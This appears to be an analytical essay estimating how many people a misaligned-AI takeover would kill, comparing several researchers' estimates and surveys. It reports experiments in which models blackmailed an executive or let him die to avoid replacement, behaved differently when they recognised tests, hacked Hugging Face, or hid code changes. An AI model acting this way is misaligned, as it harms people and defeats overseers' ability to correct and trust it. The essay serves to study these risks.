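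Some kindness might survive even ruthless competition, because an AI that cared about the long run could do whatever it took to win and then act on its kinder preferences. This would not help people who had died in the meantime.

An AI could also fail to save people because it never gets around to it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out small tasks unrelated to their main work, even when those tasks need few resources, because someone still has to organise them. Redwood Research thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI that is already managing a vast industrial project.

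To survive, a person has to escape all three dangers. If each separately carried a 10 percent risk of death, the chance of surviving would be 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For a 99 percent chance of survival, the risk from each would have to average about a third of one percent. Someone who is confident that nearly everyone would live must therefore be confident that the AI wouldn't need to kill to win, that it would care enough in the right way to slow its expansion, and that it wouldn't want anything terrible from people. The argument that sparing people would use few of the AI's resources supports only part of this.

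One danger that would almost certainly kill people is enough to justify a sparing probability near zero. Industrial expansion would be such a danger if the AI were completely indifferent to people, but whether AIs would care about people is disputed, so there is considerable doubt about a probability near zero too.

### Whether the death toll would be all or nothing

Besides his comparison with airliner accidents, Levin has another reason for thinking that a takeover would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. He thinks an AI would need an odd balance of motives to kill billions through careless industrial activity while leaving the rest alive. It would have to care enough to disempower people without killing them, even if that was less efficient, but too little to mind billions of deaths as a side effect.

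He also expects society's defences to hold up well until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. Once defences fail, a superintelligence could easily have far more killing power than it needed, just as nuclear arsenals grew within decades from being able to destroy one city to thousands. An AI that reshaped the climate could also kill people without intending to, because it would have many more options that suited electronics than options that suited people. Levin adds that an AI might not weigh costs rationally, and could try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

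The air-crash comparison fits industrial expansion better than it fits war or disease. Passengers die together because they all hit the ground at once, and boiling oceans would likewise leave nowhere on Earth to escape to. But Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill well under half of humanity, and an AI that started one to seize power might have no reason to kill the survivors. Levin's own examples don't clearly support an all-or-nothing pattern either. If overwhelmed hospitals make a pandemic ten times deadlier, a disease that would have killed 1 percent of people kills 10 percent.

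Levin's expectation that people would fight back also assumes that they would notice the danger in time. An AI might avoid bloodshed during the takeover for purely practical reasons, such as keeping its human allies, and cause the environmental damage only once nobody could resist. If it cared about people just enough to build some shelters, but not enough to wait until everyone was inside, billions could die while others survived.

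It is easier to imagine an AI sparing a very small group than sparing about half of humanity, because an AI that wanted to preserve the species, or keep some specimens to study, would need only a few thousand people. Levin groups the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity with extinction. For people alive today, that grouping is right, since almost none of them would be among the survivors.

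## What experiments on current AI systems show about their disposition

Researchers can give current models something to gain from hurting someone and study what models do when they break rules, but they cannot give an AI full power to see how it would treat people. A few of the findings bear on whether a misaligned AI would let people live.

### Letting a person die to avoid being replaced

The most direct test is *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, they told each model to serve American interests. The model then read emails revealing that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive would replace the model that day with one that had the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's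 Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs.

In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. An automatic alert had gone to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. The model's instructions allowed this only if it was certain the alert was false, and included a warning that cancelling might affect the safety of people inside. Nobody told the model to harm the executive, but his death would prevent it from being replaced.

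Anthropic excluded models that cancelled more than 1 percent of alerts when they had no conflict with the executive, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation. Nine of the ten remaining models let the executive die in at least some of their 100 runs, and seven did so in more than half.

| Model | Let the executive die | Blackmailed him in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 79% |
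| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 95% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 0% | 65% |

Some models seem to have treated killing as much worse than blackmail. Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed the executive in most runs but almost never let him die. DeepSeek-R1 let him die more often than it blackmailed him. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests models from the same period could differ greatly in how they treated a human life.

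These rates don't measure how often the models would harm people in ordinary use. Anthropic calls the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the main scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely, and left no harmless way for a model to protect its goal. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The company said at the time that it knew of no case of such harmful behaviour in real use.

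The lethal scenario also differs from the situation of an AI that has already taken over. In the scenario, the model would lose its position and fail at its goal if it saved the executive. An AI in full power might have to give up less than a billionth of its resources to spare everyone, and a model that let one man die to save its whole goal might still make that much smaller sacrifice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether an AI would kill people to gain power than of how it would treat them afterwards.

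### Newer models, and training that carried over

Newer Claude models do far better on the blackmail test. None since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later research. The full study, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), examined what kind of training led to such improvements.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests. Despite this similarity, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

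The researchers then trained the model on different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI had no goal of its own to protect and took no action. This training worked about as well as the large set of lookalike examples, with 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

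These results support the hope that an AI can learn something general about treating people well. But a low score can also mean that a model has only learned how to behave in one kind of scenario. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained directly on scenarios like the tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus in unfamiliar situations.

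Even the more successful training carried over only to other simulated situations, such as the fictional office dilemmas, which are very different from having control of the world. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might work less well on more capable models, though they had seen no sign of this.

The three tests behind the averages covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They didn't include the server-room scenario, so a perfect score on blackmail doesn't show that a newer model would save the executive. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic also described newer models that, acting as agents in simulated work, altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript.

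Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail happened because the older models had too little safety training for this kind of task, so they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the high rates weaker evidence of a settled wish to survive, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI with real power that acted out a story about killing people would kill just as many as one that wanted to kill them.

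### Why low risk today says little about sparing

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed that part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report.

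If a model is harmless because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, its harmlessness is almost no evidence of what it would do with more power. Even a violent prisoner can't attack people in the street from a locked cell. Limited capability reduces the takeover probability, p, while it lasts, but it doesn't affect the sparing probability, s, which concerns only AIs capable enough to take over.

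Findings about the disposition of current AI systems may not hold for long. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models' tendencies, as well as their capabilities, might change suddenly as the models get larger.

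Some evidence comes from models that broke rules when nobody had written a scenario to tempt them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the attack as closely resembling the course a takeover attempt would follow. The two main differences it gives are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

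The Hugging Face attack is limited evidence of goodwill toward people, because the agents had become fixated on their evaluation and people were mostly irrelevant to it. Christiano argues that current training produces AIs that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If an AI like that took over, people's survival would depend on whether it also had some concern for them, which the attack didn't test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. If that is right, the attack is even weaker evidence of what an AI would want to do with people.

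In one test, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Stopping a computer program is very different from killing a person, but the result fits the worry that an AI might remove anything that competes with it while the contest is still going on.

### Tests that a model can recognise

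A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined this in the 2025 study by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the model concluded that it was in a test in 64.8 percent and that the situation was real in 21.4 percent. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real.

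This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model that was already inclined towards blackmail might have been more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how a test might score them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suspects that the models' guesses about what a test was measuring partly explain the difference. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even if they didn't accurately measure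 how often each one would misbehave.

It is now a standard objection to favourable results that the model may have recognised it was being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic in a March review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

More realistic tests would help predict how models behave in office tasks, but would help much less in predicting how an AI would treat people after a takeover. No AI system has held effectively all power over human affairs, and a model told that it did would have good reason to doubt it. If it promised to protect everyone, it might be sincere or might be giving the answer it expected its developers to want. Even a sincere promise wouldn't show what a later, far more capable system would do.

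### How far someone at 50 percent should move

Someone who gives a 50 percent chance that an AI would spare people after a takeover could reasonably lower that figure because so many models in the 2025 study let a man die. The models did so deliberately, explaining in their written reasoning why his death would serve their goal. In the blackmail experiment, some models called their plan unethical but went ahead anyway because their goal was at stake. If an AI's better behaviour also depends on the character it is playing, as the experiment with names suggests, that behaviour could disappear once the AI had no reason to keep playing that character.

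Other evidence supports a higher estimate of the chance that the AI would spare people. Kutasov and colleagues needed only a modest amount of training to make a model more considerate in situations quite unlike the training. Developers have a strong commercial interest in such training, so even an AI that resisted human control might keep some reluctance to kill. If sparing people required only a tiny sacrifice, a weak reluctance could be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) compares trusting what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with trusting what a typical human would. He finds the choice close but leans towards Claude. He is nevertheless very worried about future systems.

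A model that would rather accept replacement than blackmail anyone probably wouldn't seize power, so good test results are mainly evidence that a takeover is less likely. They are also evidence that an AI that did take over would spare people, but only if some of the good behaviour survives in an AI whose training has otherwise failed badly. Worrying test results mostly don't have this limitation.

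Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these considerations could matter. In a simplified case, the AI would spare either everyone or no one, and the initial probability that it would spare everyone is 50 percent. If the findings are 1.5 times as likely when the AI would kill everyone as when it would spare everyone, that probability falls to 40 percent. If the ratio is reversed, it rises to 60 percent.

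A much larger ratio is hard to defend in either direction, because most of the findings would be unsurprising whether or not the AI would spare people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity might still let an executive die to protect its goal, and one that would kill everyone might still get a perfect score on a blackmail test, especially if it recognised the test. Someone who starts at a 50 percent chance that the AI would spare people should therefore probably stay between about 40 and 60 percent. With a 10 percent chance of takeover, 40 percent corresponds to 492 million expected deaths and 60 percent to 328 million.

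To raise their estimate of the probability that an AI would spare people from 50 to 90 percent, a person would need evidence nine times as likely if the AI would spare people as if it would not. Better experiments might provide some of it. Researchers could test models whose alignment training had clearly failed, starting with cases where a model would lose everything by saving someone. They could then gradually reduce the loss to almost nothing and record when each model began to save people.

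## What people who have studied the question estimate

Many people have published a "P(doom)", but very few have estimated how deadly a takeover would be. Most of the existing estimates are either near 50 percent or above 85 percent. The most detailed is in the Redwood Research notes, where Greenblatt shows enough of his working that a reader can change one number and recalculate the total.

### How Greenblatt gets to half

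Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. He first wrote them to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did. He begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive.

1. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive, either because it cares about people or because others would reward it for sparing them.
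2. A slight motive could still fail, for instance if the AI is impatient or is racing other AIs. He puts the chance of that at 20 percent, which leaves a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough. He rounds this to 70.
3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome such obstacles. He therefore cuts the 20 percent to 15, which raises the 68 percent to 72.
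4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which makes survival slightly likelier still.

He estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The extinction cases add 15 percentage points to expected deaths. The remaining 10 percent chance, in which a large fraction but not everyone dies, adds about 7 points, and cases in which a smaller fraction die add another 7. Expansion therefore kills around 30 percent of people in expectation.

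He estimates an 8 percent chance that an active wish to kill people would cause many deaths and a 4 percent chance that it would cause extinction. If expansion doesn't wipe everyone out anyway, he guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25 percent of people in expectation, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. Overall, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about 35 percent of people dying in the remaining cases.

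f = 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt doesn't show how he combines the three dangers, but his totals are about right if the dangers are independent. The chance that none of them causes extinction is then 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78 percent, so extinction is 22 percent likely, close to his estimate of 25 percent. A random person has about a 70 percent chance of surviving the AI's expansion, 93 percent of surviving any active wish to kill, and 75 percent of surviving the struggle for power. Multiplying these gives a 49 percent chance of surviving all three, so about half of people would be expected to die.

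Greenblatt gives the least argument for his 25 percent figure for the struggle. He writes that the struggle might kill most people or almost nobody, and 25 percent is his guess. The figure still matters nearly as much as the one for expansion. If expansion killed no one, his other two figures would still imply that about 30 percent of people die.

### How much rests on the AI having a motive

In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gave separate figures for the two kinds of motive. He estimated a chance of about 35 percent that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He put trade with distant agents at 75 percent, assuming that the AI cares about such trade and that nobody offers it more for some other outcome. If the two motives were independent, at least one would hold 84 percent of the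 time, close to his original 85 percent. The combined figure should be lower, because he accepts that the motives are correlated and because the 75 percent depends on those assumptions.

Most of Greenblatt's optimism about expansion comes from trade, the more speculative of the two motives for sparing people. If trade is given no weight and his other estimates are kept, the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people falls from 85 to 35 percent, and the chance that it has one strong enough to do so falls to about 30 percent. In his bad expansion cases, roughly 88 percent of people die on average. Carrying these figures through the rest of his steps raises the share of people killed from half to about three quarters.

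One commenter gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care "even a little bit" for any reason. This person assigned about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10 percent to present or future dealings with aliens. If the midpoint, 12.5 percent, replaces Greenblatt's 85 percent, the same calculation gives a lethality of about 86 percent. Another commenter put the chance of the AI being nice at no more than about 25 percent, and gave trade more than 1 percent only because the reasoning against it might be wrong.

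Two people can accept the same structure and most of the same numbers, yet one can estimate a 50 percent chance that the AI would spare people and the other 14 percent.

### An estimate that keeps moving

Greenblatt has changed his estimate several times. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and thought everyone would die in two thirds of those cases. When someone asked why the figure was so high, he replied that that day he felt it was more like a third. He later edited the comment to give a 40 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than half of people and a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent. The revised estimates allow an expected death toll of 30 to 70 percent of people, depending on how many die within each range.

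The 2025 notes put expected deaths from an AI takeover at half of all people. In the discussion that followed, he became more pessimistic again. He raised the chance that the AI's expansion kills most people from 25 percent to about 35 percent, and put the chance of extinction or something close to it at about 25 percent. He didn't publish a new total, but his method gives about 55 percent with these numbers.

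Some of the movement comes from definitions. The 2023 figures don't count someone as killed if an AI freezes their brain and revives them later, and Greenblatt said that much of the later change came from his uncertainty about what counts as extinction. Even so, his central estimate has stayed around a half throughout, and the swings of 10 or 15 points give a fair idea of how precise it is.

### Christiano and Shlegeris

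The best-known early estimate comes from Christiano's 2023 reply to Soares. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". In a separate list that year, he gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one.

The two statements agree only loosely, even though 11 is half of 22. The 11 percent covers only deaths within ten years of building powerful AI, while 7 of the 22 points are for later takeovers by systems that AIs have built. If all the deaths came from the takeovers in the other 15 points, nearly three quarters of those takeovers would kill most people. Christiano himself warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next. Only the 15 percent had much to do with his work, and he advised people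 not to defer even to that.

An 11 percent chance that most people die implies between about 450 million and 900 million expected deaths, depending on whether just over half of people die or everyone does.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35 percent and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill. Combining that probability with Greenblatt's estimate gives 1.4 billion expected deaths, or about a one in six chance of dying for each person alive today. Greenblatt said in the same discussion that he expected most of the deaths within a few years of the takeover, although full extinction could take much longer.

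### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the high end, though neither seems to have published a separate number for lethality. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects public P(doom) figures, lists Yudkowsky at above 95 percent. If "doom" there means that AI kills everyone, the takeover probability and the lethality must each be above 95 percent, because P(doom) is their product and neither can exceed 100 percent.

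Soares commented under his 2023 post that he saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't pass through something he would clearly count as death. He thought it unlikely that people would survive but be confined to the solar system. But he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Some of those futures would count as survival under the Redwood Research definition, for instance if aliens revived people who were glad of it. Under that definition, his estimate of deaths would be somewhat lower than his language suggests.

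The same method doesn't work for people with middling P(doom) figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46 percent, but in his own list that is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It includes takeovers that kill nobody, as well as 15 percentage points for outcomes like a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Reading it as the chance of dying in a takeover would overstate that chance by a factor of about four.

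### Checking Levin's 89 percent

Levin, whose 2026 reply to Greenblatt argued that the death toll would probably be all or nothing, gives three probabilities for what superintelligence does:

- 29 percent that it causes extinction or leaves only a tiny captive remnant
- 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- 63 percent that it kills fewer than 1 percent

Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. That is far above Greenblatt's figure, even though Levin thinks the most likely outcome is that almost nobody dies.

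If about half of people die in the middle group, the three outcomes together imply that 33 percent of people die on average (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5). To get from 33 percent to 89 percent, Levin has to divide by 0.37, the combined probability of the two deadly outcomes. He therefore counts every deadly outcome as a takeover and none of the remaining 63 percent as one.

Levin may intend this, since he describes the low-death outcomes as ones where the AI is constrained or fairly well aligned. But under the Redwood Research definition, an AI that seized all power and killed almost nobody would still count as having taken over. The more such takeovers Levin's 63 percent includes, the lower his figure for lethality.

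| Bloodless takeovers, out of the 63 points | Chance of takeover | Share killed, given takeover | Overall share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 89% | 33% |
| 10 | 47% | 70% | 33% |
| 20 | 57% | 58% | 33% |
| 29 | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| 63 | 100% | 33% | 33% |

If a little under half of Levin's low-death outcomes are bloodless takeovers, he and Greenblatt agree exactly on lethality. Levin's expected deaths stay at 2.7 billion in every row, because counting bloodless takeovers lowers lethality (f) and raises the probability of takeover (p) by the same factor. The two numbers must use the same definition of takeover, so it is a mistake to multiply Levin's 89 percent by someone else's takeover probability. For example, multiplying it by Shlegeris's 35 percent gives 2.6 billion deaths, almost twice what Shlegeris's own views imply.

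### The individual estimates side by side

The third column below assumes a 10 percent chance of takeover for everyone, so that only lethality differs. The last column uses each person's own takeover probability, where there is one.

| Estimate | Share killed, given takeover | Expected deaths if p = 10% | Own value of p | Expected deaths with own p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, if "doom" means everyone dies | over 95% | over 779 million | over 95% | over 7.8 billion |
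| Levin, 2026 | 89%, or less with bloodless takeovers | up to 730 million | 37% or more | 2.7 billion |
| Commenter who doubts that the AI would care | about 86% | 705 million | none given | |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | about 50% | 410 million | none given | |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | about 50% | 410 million | 35% within ten years | 1.4 billion |
| Christiano, 2023 | half of takeovers kill most people | 205–410 million | 22% | 450–900 million |

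The Christiano row leaves out deaths in takeovers that kill fewer than half of people, so it is a slight underestimate.

Among the people who estimated both the probability of a takeover and its lethality, expected deaths differ by a factor of more than eight, while lethality differs by a factor of about two. Much of their disagreement about expected deaths is therefore about how likely a takeover is. None of them is close to confident that a takeover would kill few people.

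### What polls and surveys add

Very few polls distinguish a deadly takeover from a bloodless one. In one that did, held in December 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, twelve people estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, causes mass loss of life. The median was 15 percent, and the median for disempowerment *without* mass loss of life was the same.

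Someone who held both medians, and who thought that only takeovers cause such catastrophes, would expect half of takeovers to be deadly. Lethality also depends on how many people those takeovers kill. It would be 5 percent if each deadly takeover killed 10 percent of the population, which was the poll's example of a global catastrophe, and 50 percent if each killed everyone.

One participant gave 15 percent to a deadly catastrophe and 60 percent to disempowerment without deaths, partly because they thought sparing the Earth would delay the AI by only about a month. On those numbers, one takeover in five is deadly, so lethality is at most 20 percent, well below any of the estimates in the table. Of the 21 people who answered a question about what counts as doom, around 80 percent did not include disempowerment alone.

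A survey of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026 had more respondents, but its question was less useful for estimating deaths because it asked for the combined chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 percent and the mean 34, with answers ranging from 5 to 95. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two respondents who both answered 25 percent could therefore expect very different numbers of deaths. The respondents also all attended the same summit, and a critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking in the field.

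The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, also doesn't show how many deaths respondents had in mind, because it asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. That paper adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The answers from the Harvard audience and the language models have the same limitation.

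Other surveys cover deaths caused by AI but not takeover specifically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates made in May and June 2026 by a panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of people die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In an earlier tournament, whose results the institute published in 2023, the median estimates for an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 were 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record.

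These catastrophes include ones in which people use AI as a weapon, so the survey answer gives only an upper limit on how likely a takeover is to kill this many people. If someone accepts the median expert's 10 percent for rapid progress and thinks a takeover is 20 percent likely by 2100, the chance that a takeover would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years is at most 50 percent. If they think a takeover is 10 percent likely or less, the survey answer sets no limit.

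*Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, doesn't help estimate deaths from AI takeover because it counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in losses, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic if it caused losses above $100 billion.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

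Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris are among those who estimate about a half, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. Greenblatt gave his 2023 figures in the same discussion as Christiano, and Shlegeris was agreeing with a colleague's calculation. Levin was answering Greenblatt, and the EA Forum participant relied on Christiano's guess of a month's delay. If that guess is badly wrong, or if AIs don't care about resources in the way it assumes, most of the lower estimates are wrong.

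More time and discussion might not resolve the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work on the question for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. One source of the remaining disagreement was whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, which bears directly on how lethal a takeover would be.

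Nobody has a track record on this question either. Researchers can score forecasts of AI capabilities, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. But people who can predict test scores a year ahead may not be able to predict the motives of a system that doesn't exist yet. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to forecast AI catastrophe from reference classes, which are records of broadly similar events, but he acknowledged that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Greenblatt's comparison with human coups, and his critics' reasons for rejecting it, show how much such estimates depend on which precedent someone picks.

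Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A reader of Greenblatt's notes likewise wondered whether people know enough to put a number on the question. That doubt applies as much to an estimate of 1 percent lethality as to one of 50 percent, and also to the claim that a takeover would almost certainly spare everyone, since that is an estimate too.

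## How far priorities change between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being spared

Christiano and Greenblatt, who both put lethality near one half, don't think the exact figure matters much. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt wrote that moving from 25 percent expected deaths to 90 percent "probably shouldn't alter your actions much".

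Christiano also said he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, and Greenblatt said a takeover would disempower people even if it didn't wipe them out. Anyone who accepts premise 3, that people alive today care mainly about their own survival, can't appeal to either reason. For them, raising the chance of being spared from 10 to 90 percent removes eight ninths of the harm.

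### How alarming a 50 percent chance of death is

Christiano defended his view in 2023 against Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk. Dai asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of other human tendencies, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. For purely selfish reasons, Dai might prefer that such an AI kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could want things for people that they would hate, and said he was rejecting only the claim that it would be indifferent to them.

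Dai's larger worry was that Christiano's readers would become too complacent about AI takeover. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on respecting people's wishes could give them a small utopia, so readers might think a takeover offered a 50 percent chance of death and a 50 percent chance of a long and happy life. That might not seem so bad compared with halting AI and dying of old age. Dai thought "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" could be a reasonable simplification for many audiences. Christiano replied that he objected to this message because he thought it was wrong. He considered a 50 percent chance of AI killing everyone "practically as alarming" as a 95 percent chance, and a much better guess.

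Dai found this puzzling, since a 95 percent chance should be almost twice as alarming as a 50 percent chance. Christiano then said that losing control of the future with a 50 percent chance of dying was about 70 percent as alarming to him as losing control with a 90 percent chance of dying. Even if the right figure was 50 percent rather than 70, he thought the gap was tiny compared with other differences between people, such as whether they believed a takeover could really happen.

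Dai is right about the deaths, which are 1.9 times as many at 95 percent as at 50. Christiano's 70 percent makes sense only if losing control is bad in itself. If L is how bad that loss is compared with dying, his number implies

(L + 0.5) / (L + 0.9) = 0.7

which gives an L of about 0.43. In other words, losing control is about as bad as a 43 percent chance of death. Many people might agree, but premise 3 sets L close to zero, and a 50 percent chance of death is then only 56 percent as alarming as a 90 percent chance. The gap widens at lower lethalities. Between 10 and 90 percent lethality, alarm rises 2.5-fold for someone with Christiano's L and ninefold for someone who cares only about surviving.

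Christiano is also right that people disagree more about other things, especially how likely a takeover is. But he and Dai were arguing about chances of death between 50 and 95 percent, so their exchange gives no reason to think that a 10 percent chance of death is practically as alarming as a 90 percent chance.

Another commenter said their alarm grew with the logarithm of the expected harm, so doubling the odds didn't double their effort. They would take precautions if their house had a 30 percent chance of flooding this week, and probably the same ones at 80 percent. This is sensible when precautions are cheap. If a flood would do $200,000 of damage, a $5,000 barrier that was sure to stop it would be worth buying at either probability, but a $100,000 barrier would be worth buying only at 80 percent.

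The same commenter suspected that Christiano and Dai were comparing extinction with different alternatives. If the alternative is ordinary survival, even odds of extinction are reason enough to act. Whether the odds are even or 20 to 1 matters much more if the alternative is utopia. Dai thought this was part of the disagreement.

### What it might cost to save a life

Suppose spending $10 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10 to 9.9 percent. This price is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. With 8.2 billion people alive, the spending would save 8.2 million lives in expectation if every takeover killed everyone, and proportionally fewer if takeovers were less lethal.

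| Sparing probability (s) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 million | $1,400 |
| 30% | 5.7 million | $1,700 |
| 50% | 4.1 million | $2,400 |
| 70% | 2.5 million | $4,100 |
| 90% | 0.82 million | $12,200 |

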